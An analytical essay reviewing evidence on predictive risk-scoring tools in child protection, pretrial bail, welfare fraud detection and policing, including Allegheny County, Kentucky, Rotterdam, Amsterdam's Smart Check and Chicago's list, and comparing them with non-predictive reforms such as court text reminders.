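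A spokesperson for the education department told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the state needed such tools because education was unequal. In the year before The Markup's report, 94% of white pupils, 82% of Hispanic pupils and 71% of Black pupils graduated on time. The department's defence would be good if the warnings led to help that closed this gap. The Markup reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation for pupils it labelled high-risk. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out an effect, but it doesn't show a benefit either.

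### Allegheny before and after

Allegheny County gave its hotline tool to every call screener, so its first evaluators had no untreated group. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared 31,190 children reported from January 2015 to July 2016 with 33,966 reported from December 2016 to May 2018. They included only reports that screeners were free to screen out.

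They counted an investigation as accurate if the county went on to open a case or link the report to an existing one, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. After adjusting for differences in the families, they found the following:

| Measure | Before the tool | With the tool | Change in percentage points |
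|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 43.0% | 49.5% | +6.5 |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 45.5% | 45.4% | −0.1 |
| Accurate screen-outs, all children | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Children investigated | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 (not significant) |

The gain is about 24 more accurate investigations a month, nearly all of them involving white children. But screeners may also have turned away about 11 more children a month who were soon reported again, though this increase could be due to chance.

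Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also fitted a trend to the monthly figures, using interrupted time series analysis, and found a decline that the average doesn't show. The share of accurate investigations rose by about ten percentage points when the tool was introduced, then fell by almost half a point a month, compared with a fifth of a point a month before the tool was introduced. The faster decline would have cancelled more than two-fifths of the initial rise by spring 2018. The change in pace is not statistically significant, so some of the apparent fading may be noise.

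Their figures on workload show how much a before-and-after comparison can depend on its assumptions. The share of children investigated was about three points lower with the tool, which looks like less intrusion into families. But that share had already been falling by 0.45 points a month, and it stopped falling when the tool was introduced. If the decline had continued for another 17 months, the share would have dropped by more than seven points. On that reading, the tool led to more investigations than there would otherwise have been, especially of Black children, for whom the earlier decline was steeper. Without a control group, we can't tell which reading is right.

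The county made several other changes when it introduced the tool. Screeners, who used to gather information for supervisors, began recommending decisions themselves. The county had required a home visit before screening out a report on a household with any child under seven, and it lowered that age to under four. It also added new grounds for a visit, including four or more referrals in two years without an investigation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore credit their results to the tool "and associated policies". They also note that these results measure process, and that a county would still have to relate them to goals such as safety. A new case shows that an investigator found something to act on, but not that the child was safer afterwards.

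### Smaller racial gaps, and how they shrank

A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined 79,725 discretionary referrals in Allegheny from 2010 to September 2019 and reached a more favourable conclusion. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company.

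Before the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. With the tool, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same risk score and similar allegations, it shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison, because the county must investigate every allegation of abuse regardless of its score. Using those cases as a control group, they estimate that the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

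The screening gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then rebounded. It stayed smaller only among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it had narrowed by 6.0 points out of 9.2. Investigation is the default for most of these referrals, so the lasting change seems to come more from a rule attached to the score than from the information in it.

The racial gap also narrowed partly because screeners sent more high-risk white families to an investigator. This fits the 2019 evaluation, in which white children accounted for nearly all the extra accurate investigations. Whether the extra investigations left white families better off depends on how much good an investigation does.

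Rittenhouse and colleagues think Black and white children both benefited. The share of all referrals that screeners turned away but that still ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Child protection agencies most want to avoid these errors. But removal is also what later versions of the model predict, and the calculation treats every removal as a sign of severe maltreatment. The researchers acknowledge that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens.

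They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, no other change in screening coincided with the tool, but the 2019 evaluation lists several. The new rules on home visits applied only to discretionary referrals, so using mandatory investigations as a control group can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the tool. However, the change was concentrated at the highest scores, which suggests that the tool was responsible, since the county already expected to investigate most of those families without a preliminary visit.

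### Children at the investigation threshold

None of these Allegheny results shows whether children came to less harm. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) comes closer by comparing children just above and just below a threshold at which investigation becomes the default. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care than those just below it. The effects were similar for boys and girls, across races and at different ages. The researchers think the investigation itself made the difference, rather than foster care or the jailing of a parent.

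This result is some of the most encouraging evidence for the fourth link in the chain, that interventions help the people who receive them. It agrees with signs from the Colorado trial that well-chosen investigations protect children. However, the evidence is about investigations, and a county could investigate more borderline families without a predictive model. It also does not cover families with low scores, for whom a visit may do little.

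The same study found that an investigation made a parent more likely to go to jail. Sometimes jailing the parent will have protected a child from a violent adult. In other cases, an investigation of neglect may have led to a prosecution for something else, and a child may have lost a parent's care and income. Two months is too short to learn how those families fared.

### Morning meetings and 121 counties

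In the western county where only morning meetings could display the score, Haim and Vaithianathan compared one agency's morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool arrived. This method accounts for any lasting difference between the two sessions. They used about 130,000 records, each covering one person in one referral. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often assigned the families they did investigate to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change.

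That is nearly the reverse of Douglas County, where the score's small effect was on high-risk reports. Supporters of the tools hope for this result when they argue that a low score can spare a family. But the effects were small, and Haim and Vaithianathan did not link them to injuries or any other measure of how families did.

Other agencies use predictions once an investigation is under way. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) matched more than a million investigations from before and after the adoption of such tools in 121 counties across eight states. The most common tool estimates a child's chance of another confirmed finding of maltreatment within a year. If the estimate is above 50%, the caseworker reviews the file in depth and a supervisor reviews it separately.

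Confirmed findings fell by about 1% overall, roughly the change that accompanies a three-point drop in a county's poverty rate. They fell among Black and Hispanic children and did not change significantly among white children. But they rose among children from low-income families and among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance.

The tools directed more state attention towards the poor, but they did not simply reproduce racial inequality, as many critics had expected them to. Whether the extra findings were good for poor children depends on whether they were correct. The children may have gained if supervisors caught real abuse that a busy caseworker had missed. But if the second review made officials more willing to classify poverty as neglect, the structural critique fully applies.

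Eiermann found no reduction in later confirmed maltreatment, although preventing maltreatment is one of the tools' stated aims. This is evidence against the hopeful reading, but it isn't decisive, because an agency that reviews high-risk families more closely will also find more maltreatment to confirm. Results also differed between counties. Because every flag came with two extra reviews, the study can't separate the score's effect on the findings from that of the reviews.

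### Kentucky judges and their old habits

Kentucky has the longest record of how officials use risk scores. The state had used some form of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s, but judges did not have to consider a risk assessment when setting bail until a 2011 law required it.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to measure what changed after the law took effect. In the first months, the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring them to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on the study. The rise was larger for defendants with low or moderate scores, as the law intended. But the overall share released rose only a little, likely in part because many people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

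By early 2016, more than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways", and the research director of a Kentucky policy centre said they were overriding the tool's findings.

Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased in Kentucky, while detention fell only slightly. In the New York simulation of bail decisions, better sorting allowed a large cut in detention with no rise in missed hearings. Kentucky's results are what one would expect if judges released more people without choosing them much better. The change may still have been worthwhile, since each person released kept their liberty before any conviction, but the tool did not remove the trade-off between liberty and safety, as its supporters had hoped it would.

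Virginia used risk assessment at a later stage, to help judges decide which offenders to divert from prison. It tested the approach in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) chose Virginia and Kentucky for their brief because both had made early, statewide reforms explicitly aimed at reducing jail and prison populations. According to the American Constitution Society's page for *Roadblock to Reform*, their main finding is that many judges ignore the tools' recommendations.

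Judges may have good reasons to do so, as the Dane County trial suggested, but they also face lopsided incentives. Newspapers may name a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody writes about the defendant who spent three weeks in jail and would have caused no trouble if released. A score doesn't change those incentives, so it is not surprising that judges gradually returned to their earlier practice once attention to a new law had faded.

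### Mecklenburg County, where the change came before the score

In 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, replaced an older risk assessment with the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-fact tool that Dane County later tested, and changed its bail policies at the same time. The research organisation MDRC evaluated the two changes together. Its *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that officials released more people on a written promise or an unsecured bond and required money bail less often. Fewer people were in jail than would have been without the reforms. MDRC found no evidence that more defendants missed court or faced new charges, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges than before.

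Fewer cases also ended in guilty pleas and convictions. A person in jail has a strong reason to plead guilty if a plea is the quickest way home, and MDRC suggests that people who were already free felt less of that pressure. This may be the most important effect for defendants, because a conviction can leave someone without a job or a home for years.

MDRC looked at when each decision occurred and found that most of the change in release conditions came before anyone had completed the assessment. The information in the score can therefore have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions, although a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with all of the changes. People were apparently better off because officials had decided to detain fewer of them, which the county could have done with its old tool or with none.

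Supporters can reasonably reply that the assessment may have made the rest of the reform politically possible, because a county may find it easier to release more people if it can say it is using a scientific tool. One county's history can't show whether this is true. If it is, the tool helped by giving officials confidence or political cover, and a more accurate model built on more data would not necessarily have helped more.

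### Overrides, fading and the next evaluations

If officials undo a tool's effects by ignoring it, one answer is to make them follow it. A study of several sites by Lowder and colleagues (2021), *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, seems to support this. It matched 2,631 defendants who had a risk assessment with defendants who did not, 1,580 from the same year and 3,185 from the year before. Those with an assessment were more likely to be released without paying. Where decisions followed the guidelines attached to the score, defendants were also more likely to be released at all and spent less time in jail, though rearrests were slightly more common.

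Officials choose when to follow the guidelines. They may depart from them mainly in harder cases, where detention is more likely whatever the guidelines recommend. Comparing cases where officials followed the guidelines to cases with no assessment therefore overstates what a court would achieve by requiring compliance.

Allegheny's default is a middle course because a supervisor can overrule it but must act to do so. The narrower racial gap lasted in exactly the cases subject to the default, and the study of children at the threshold suggests that some of the extra investigations prevented injuries. In the Colorado trial, however, workers who went against high scores mostly seem to have been right. A default makes more sense where staff know little that the model doesn't, or where they have a habit that the agency has good reason to break.

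A tool's measured effect can fade while the tool is still doing good. In the western county, the same workers handled morning and afternoon referrals. If they learned from the morning scores which low-risk families they could safely leave alone, they could have applied the lesson in the afternoon, which would shrink the measured difference. That explanation doesn't fit Kentucky, where the rate of release without bail itself fell back towards its old level.

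Timing matters for the ten projects that ACF is now funding, whose grants last three years. The first Allegheny evaluation covered only the 18 months after full launch. In Kentucky, a study that ended after a few months would have found a 13-point gain and missed the later decline. A state with several counties could start them on different dates, using those still waiting as a control group, and delay other policy changes until the last county has started. It would also need to keep collecting data on injuries and removals after the grant ends.

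## Audits, inquiries and interviews on systems in use

A trial can find no average effect even if officials have wrongly accused some families of fraud. Auditors, public inquiries and journalists can find out what happened to those families and why, and interviews can show how staff use a score day to day. A single case proves that a harm can occur but not how often, and investigators are more likely to examine failures than successes.

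### Prediction and data matching

Many scandals over automated decisions involved no prediction. *Data matching* compares two sets of records to find contradictions. If a person may own at most €7,000 while on welfare and bank records show €12,000, the office has a discrepancy to check. A predictive model instead estimates the chance of a problem that nobody has found yet. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, a public entry about Rotterdam's welfare model, links to several simpler data-matching checks, including one for welfare recipients whose assets may exceed the limit. Michigan's Birth Match system, which flags babies born to parents who have lost their rights to another child, also looks up a past event rather than estimating a risk.

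Matching records can do great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. Failures like this are a reason to doubt that linking records will improve services by itself, but they aren't evidence against predictive models.

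### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model to detect incorrect childcare benefit claims and possible fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model treated applicants' nationality as a risk factor. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. In 2014, people of foreign descent were eight times more likely than people of Dutch descent to be selected for further checks, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports.

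Being selected could ruin a family. Parents had to repay the entire benefit if officials decided they had acted with intent or gross negligence, even if they could not afford to. Families fell into debt, couples divorced and some children entered care. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice", according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

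The model was only one of the ways officials chose parents to investigate, though people often cite the scandal as proof of what predictive models do. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, writes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played. Mistakes were so costly because of the repayment rule. If officials had picked the same number of parents at random and treated them the same way, many families would still have lost everything, though fewer of them would have been of foreign descent.

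Extra data did harm at the Dutch tax administration. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for processing applicants' dual nationality and found that it should have deleted this information, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

It is still unclear how many families were affected. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but in June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. The ministry had accepted many claims on the grounds that the tax authority stopped benefits without first sending a letter. According to NL Times' summary of NRC's account, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials warned from the start that a record of the letters existed, but the politicians in charge blocked its use. The ministry replied that nobody could establish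 the number without reassessing every file. The courts are still deciding what the state owes. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Rotterdam's 315 facts

Rotterdam used a predictive model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city expected it to prevent overpayments and to spare people whose circumstances were unlikely to have changed. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. People could lose their benefit over a small error.

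The consulting firm Accenture helped the city build the model, which used 315 facts about each person from the welfare department's own files. These included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. The model was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, and its label for fraud also covered honest mistakes.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks of 100 people would find a problem with 20, checks of 100 people chosen by the model would find a problem with 30, and the other 70 would be investigated despite having done nothing wrong. That improvement might still have been useful to the city, but it is small for a model that used 315 variables.

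To test for bias, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and compared the scores. It ran similar tests on the other variables. Women, parents, young people, people who spoke little Dutch, and people with money problems or addictions got higher scores, which marked them as more suspicious. Lighthouse could not tell whether these groups broke the rules more often, or how many people were wrongly flagged, because the city withheld investigation outcomes for each group.

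Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already raised similar concerns in 2021. In *gekleurde technologie*, it warned that using low literacy as a variable could bias the results and that people had no good way to see what part the algorithm had played in their case. It also found that the city did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city stopped using the model and tried to build a better one, but gave up because it could not rule out bias.

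The city's public description of the old model seems inconsistent with the files Lighthouse obtained. Algorithm Register states that the algorithm did not process age or health status, but Lighthouse found age among the inputs and describes the system as scoring people partly on their mental health history. The register could have misled someone who relied on it to challenge an investigation.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

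In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check, which it hoped would avoid the failures of earlier Dutch fraud algorithms. Caseworkers already reviewed every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

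The city deliberately limited the data Smart Check used. It considered 15 facts, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The designers chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias before its first use on live applications.

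The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but opposed the project as a whole. The city went ahead despite the council's argument in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The first version was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly. Figures published by Lighthouse Reports also illustrate why people can disagree about whether a model is biased:

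| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom the model flagged | 26% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. In the training data, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications had real problems, and more weight to those whose applications had none. It did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, although the gap between parents and other applicants widened.

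In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. It flagged more people than caseworkers usually did and was hardly better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

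The model failed partly because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. As a result, the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of that bias, since there were so few applications. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently during the pilot. If they did not, the city could no longer compare the model's bias with theirs.

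The project manager had a reasonable case for wanting another year of testing. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased too, against women and Dutch nationals, and ending the pilot meant going back to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, discussed with a colleague whether the money spent on the project could have paid for more staff to talk to the people the city was trying to reach. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, would have preferred an algorithm that found people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

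Amsterdam's safeguards partly worked, in that the city tested its model, published what it was doing and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam used a weak model for years. But the safeguards could not make the predictions beneficial, and nobody on welfare was better off at the end.

### Random checks as an alternative

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens with data to detect fraud and crime. It described "explosive growth" in linked government datasets (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the inquiry and had earlier advised on Smart Check, argues that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026). The commission suggests checking random samples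 or, where possible, everyone.

Ghebreab says research has found random sampling to be at least as effective as risk models. That is too strong as a general rule, since even Rotterdam's poor model found more problems than chance would have. But random checks have advantages that don't show up in a count of detected errors. They expose everyone to the same risk of an unwelcome visit, and the city can learn from them how common mistakes are. They would also have given Amsterdam training data that did not depend on whom caseworkers had suspected in the past. A city could keep a risk model, still assign a fifth of its checks at random, and compare the results every year to see whether the model was worth having.

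In May, the home affairs minister rejected parliament's request to make a discrimination self-test compulsory for public bodies, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). In its final report, the commission repeated its call to end data-driven profiling, as Cursor's *State Commission* describes.

### Chicago's list

Unlike fraud models, which are meant to catch people, Chicago's Strategic Subject List was also supposed to help the people on it. The police department and researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed it to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. An officer could then visit them, warn them of the danger and offer to connect them with social services.

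*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, evaluated a 2013 police pilot. The first list named 426 people, chosen partly for their links to others through past arrests. Compared with similar people, those on the list were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

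The department later replaced this version with others, and the evaluation can't show how well those worked. A dataset the city published in 2017 contained scores for nearly 400,000 people. Adding people did not increase the number of jobs, counsellors or safe homes that an officer could offer. The police dropped the programme in late 2019. The city's inspector general reported soon afterwards that the scores had been unreliable and that some reflected arrests that never led to a conviction.

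The Chicago case fits a failure at the third link in the chain from records to reform. The list may well have identified people in danger, since gunshot victims are concentrated in a small group. But identifying them mostly changed how the police treated them. An outreach programme that hired its own workers, reserved places in advance and kept the names from detectives would be a fairer test of the original idea.

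### Child protection tools that agencies dropped

Illinois adopted Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that the non-profit Eckerd Connects had developed in Florida after a series of child deaths. The tool selected cases already open at the state's child welfare agency for reviewers to look at first. Illinois dropped it in 2017 because, the agency's director said, it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

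The *Chicago Tribune* reported at the time that the tool had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of being killed or seriously injured within two years. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the children would have been killed or seriously injured. Some children who did die had not received a high score. Caseworkers could do little with so many extreme warnings. They had good reason to distrust numbers that were so obviously wrong, though a tool like this might still have ranked children in a useful order.

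*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma also stopped using Eckerd's tool. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools in child protection, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using one. Ohio and Oklahoma are now among the winners of ACF's grants for new predictive projects. Their experience of the earlier tool should be useful, particularly if they record why staff lost confidence in it.

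In 2018, Oregon introduced a hotline tool inspired by Allegheny's. In 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on research into racial gaps in Allegheny's scores, Oregon announced that it would replace its tool with a structured set of questions for staff, which officials hoped would reduce racial disparities. Because Oregon acted on research into another state's tool, its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether its own tool helped or harmed children. It is better evidence that a tool can lose public support before anyone has settled that question. In December 2025, StateScoop still counted Oregon among the states with counties using predictive models.

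### Choices inside the tools still in use

Investigators can also learn from tools that remain in use. When the ACLU published its survey, Allegheny County and the designers of its tool had said they were willing to share information. The ACLU then worked with outside researchers on an audit, which Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) published as *The Devil is in the Details*. They argued that many seemingly technical choices are policy decisions, and that some could disadvantage Black families and families in which someone has a disability.

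One such choice is the rule that a screener sees the highest score of any child in the referral. If each child had an independent 5% chance of scoring in the top band, a family with four children would have about an 18.5% chance of a top score, compared with 5% for a family with one. Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference will be smaller, but large families are still more likely to get a top score. One argument for the rule is that one child at risk is reason enough to visit a home. The county has to decide whether that justifies the extra investigations of large families.

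The audit also objected to variables that record whether a person had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or in contact with behavioural health services. A father who spent a month on probation at 15 still can't remove that record at 35. Such variables may improve accuracy, but they give families no way to lower their score.

Allegheny usually argues that workers make the decision and that a tool should be compared with the alternatives. That is a good answer to people who want to abolish the score but a weaker one to these objections, because the county could keep the tool and still change the highest-score rule or put a time limit on old records. It could run old cases through the current and revised versions and publish which families would have received different scores.

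Allegheny also runs Hello Baby, which uses birth, court, housing, prison and child welfare records to sort newborns into three groups by their risk of entering foster care before age three. A social worker and a specialist visit the highest-risk families to offer help, which parents can refuse. Hello Baby is closer than a hotline score to what supporters of prediction describe, because a high score leads to an offer of help. But Samant and colleagues point out that the visitors must by law report any maltreatment they observe, so accepting help can increase a family's chance of being investigated. An evaluation would have to count both the families who gained from the services and those who were reported because they accepted a visit.

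New York City uses prediction later in the process, when its children's services agency scores families already under investigation and selects some cases for extra review. The Markup reported in 2025 that the model used 279 variables and that families and their lawyers did not learn whether it had flagged them. This secrecy matters because an extra review may catch an investigator's mistake, whether the investigator was too suspicious of the family or not suspicious enough. A parent who knew about the flag could at least point out that a record was out of date or belonged to somebody else. The published description of the model does not show whether the reviews make children safer.

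### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for patterns across many such cases. They searched government documents and news reports, and consulted experts in several countries, to find automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 31 had already been in use, 9 had reached a pilot and 3 were still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive.

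The collection covers much more than predictive tools in social policy. More than half the systems were in policing and law, and 16 of those concerned facial recognition. Twelve dealt with benefit fraud and only five with child protection. The collection includes Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which led to false fraud accusations against about 40,000 people.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision, so one system could count several times:

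| Factor in the decision to cancel | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Doubts about whether the systems worked were the most common factor in the cancellations, although public debate about these tools is mostly about bias and privacy. Often the agencies themselves no longer believed the tools helped. Half of the cancellations came only after the system had been in use, and outside pressure was common in those cases. Media investigations or critical coverage played a part in 17 of these 31 cases, and government reviews or legal challenges in 18.

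Redden and colleagues could not calculate a failure rate, because governments kept no full register of the systems they used. The 31 cancellations would be about 15% of the total if agencies in these countries had used 200 systems, but less than 1% if they had used 5,000. The researchers finished their main search in 2020, so the count does not include Oregon or Smart Check.

Although the systems that reach the news are usually those that failed, the ones that outsiders can study in depth may be better than average in some ways, because an agency with a harmful tool has good reasons to hide it. Lighthouse asked dozens of cities for the kind of access that Rotterdam eventually gave, and no other agency had been as forthcoming. Amsterdam handed over its files at once, apparently because it had taken great care with its model.

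Officials choosing a tool can learn most from systems that resemble it. Those who plan to rank welfare recipients for fraud checks should have to explain why their system will avoid the problems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Those cases are less relevant to a plan to offer nurse visits to new parents, because a mistaken score would do a different kind of damage.

### What officials and workers do with scores

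Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, while interviews can cover ordinary working days and help explain why officials keep turning to data. *Datafication of Government* (Titus, 2023) grew out of personal experience. While working for the Australian government in 2016 and 2017, Titus noticed that "data-driven" kept appearing in project proposals, where supporters of a policy change appealed to data to justify it and strengthen their position. This motive differs from expecting better predictions, and an accuracy test would do little to weaken it.

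Titus then studied British civil servants who work with data on welfare and child protection, mostly through fieldwork in 2020 and 2021. Titus argues that ranking cases by risk changed how agencies defined a high-risk person and departed from earlier ways of working with vulnerable claimants. Titus also describes ambivalence among the staff who handle the data, and was hopeful that they would want to fix the problems, but thought they could do so only with political will at the top of government. People who agree to talk to a researcher may be more reflective than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence that such doubts exist inside government than of how common they are.

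In Allegheny, researchers could compare what workers said with what they did. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined interviews and observation with records of past screening decisions. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap in workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

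The interviews suggest how this happened. Workers looked at the whole situation, including the allegation itself, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. For example, a screener might discount a high score if it seemed to come from a family's long contact with public services and the new call contained little sign of danger. Most workers thought they were correcting an incomplete score, and did not describe this as a deliberate effort to reduce racial inequality.

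The 20-point figure describes a policy that the county never adopted, since the tool's designers always intended workers to have the final say. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved, because workers could have narrowed it by ignoring some children who were in danger. Statistical studies of Allegheny's decisions before and after the tool was introduced are more favourable about its effect on racial gaps. The interviews give a reason for caution about taking away workers' discretion, because forcing staff to follow the score would remove their adjustments along with any bad habits.

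### What the people affected want

Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked homeless people, county workers and service providers about an algorithm that ranks people for scarce housing. They reported the results in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*. They used comic strips to explain each stage of the system, from choosing its purpose to using its scores, and left space for people to suggest alternatives.

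Participants with no technical training criticised specific choices, including the records the model used and the outcomes it predicted. Such criticism can reveal errors that an accuracy test would not. A person who has slept outside in winter may notice sooner than a data scientist that a model leaves out people who are ill but avoid hospitals. Some participants also questioned the purpose of the ranking.

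Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked in *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people who had worked in the child welfare system or been affected by it. Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen existing problems. Some suggested letting families and the public use the data to examine the agency's conduct. Others wanted help that needed little or no technology.

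Thirty-five volunteers can't speak for every family, and people with bad memories of an agency may be more willing to attend a workshop about it. Children whom an investigation protected from abuse are also unlikely to attend. Agencies should not treat such workshops as a vote on whether to keep a tool. But participants are a good source on which kinds of help they would accept, and an agency can test their suggestions as it would a risk score, by offering the help to some families first and comparing their children's outcomes with those of children in families not yet offered it.

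## Experiments with reforms that rely little on prediction

Critics of predictive tools often say that agencies should spend the money on helping people instead of scoring them. Researchers can test that claim in trials as strictly as they test the tools. A court can text people before a hearing instead of estimating who will miss it, and a state can give money to new parents instead of ranking their children by risk. The evidence for such reforms is uneven too. Court reminders have been tested in several randomised trials, but most of the evidence on cash and child maltreatment comes from natural experiments.

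### Text messages before a hearing

In New York City, as many as 47% of people with a summons for a low-level offence have missed their hearing. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) suspected that most of them hadn't meant to, and tried two remedies. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* describes both. The first was a new summons form, with the court date at the top and a warning in bold type that missing it would lead to a warrant. The second, tested by random assignment, was a series of texts seven days, three days and one day before the hearing. Some texts suggested making a plan to get to court, some warned about the warrant, and some did both. On average the texts cut missed hearings by about 21%, and those that mentioned the warrant worked best.

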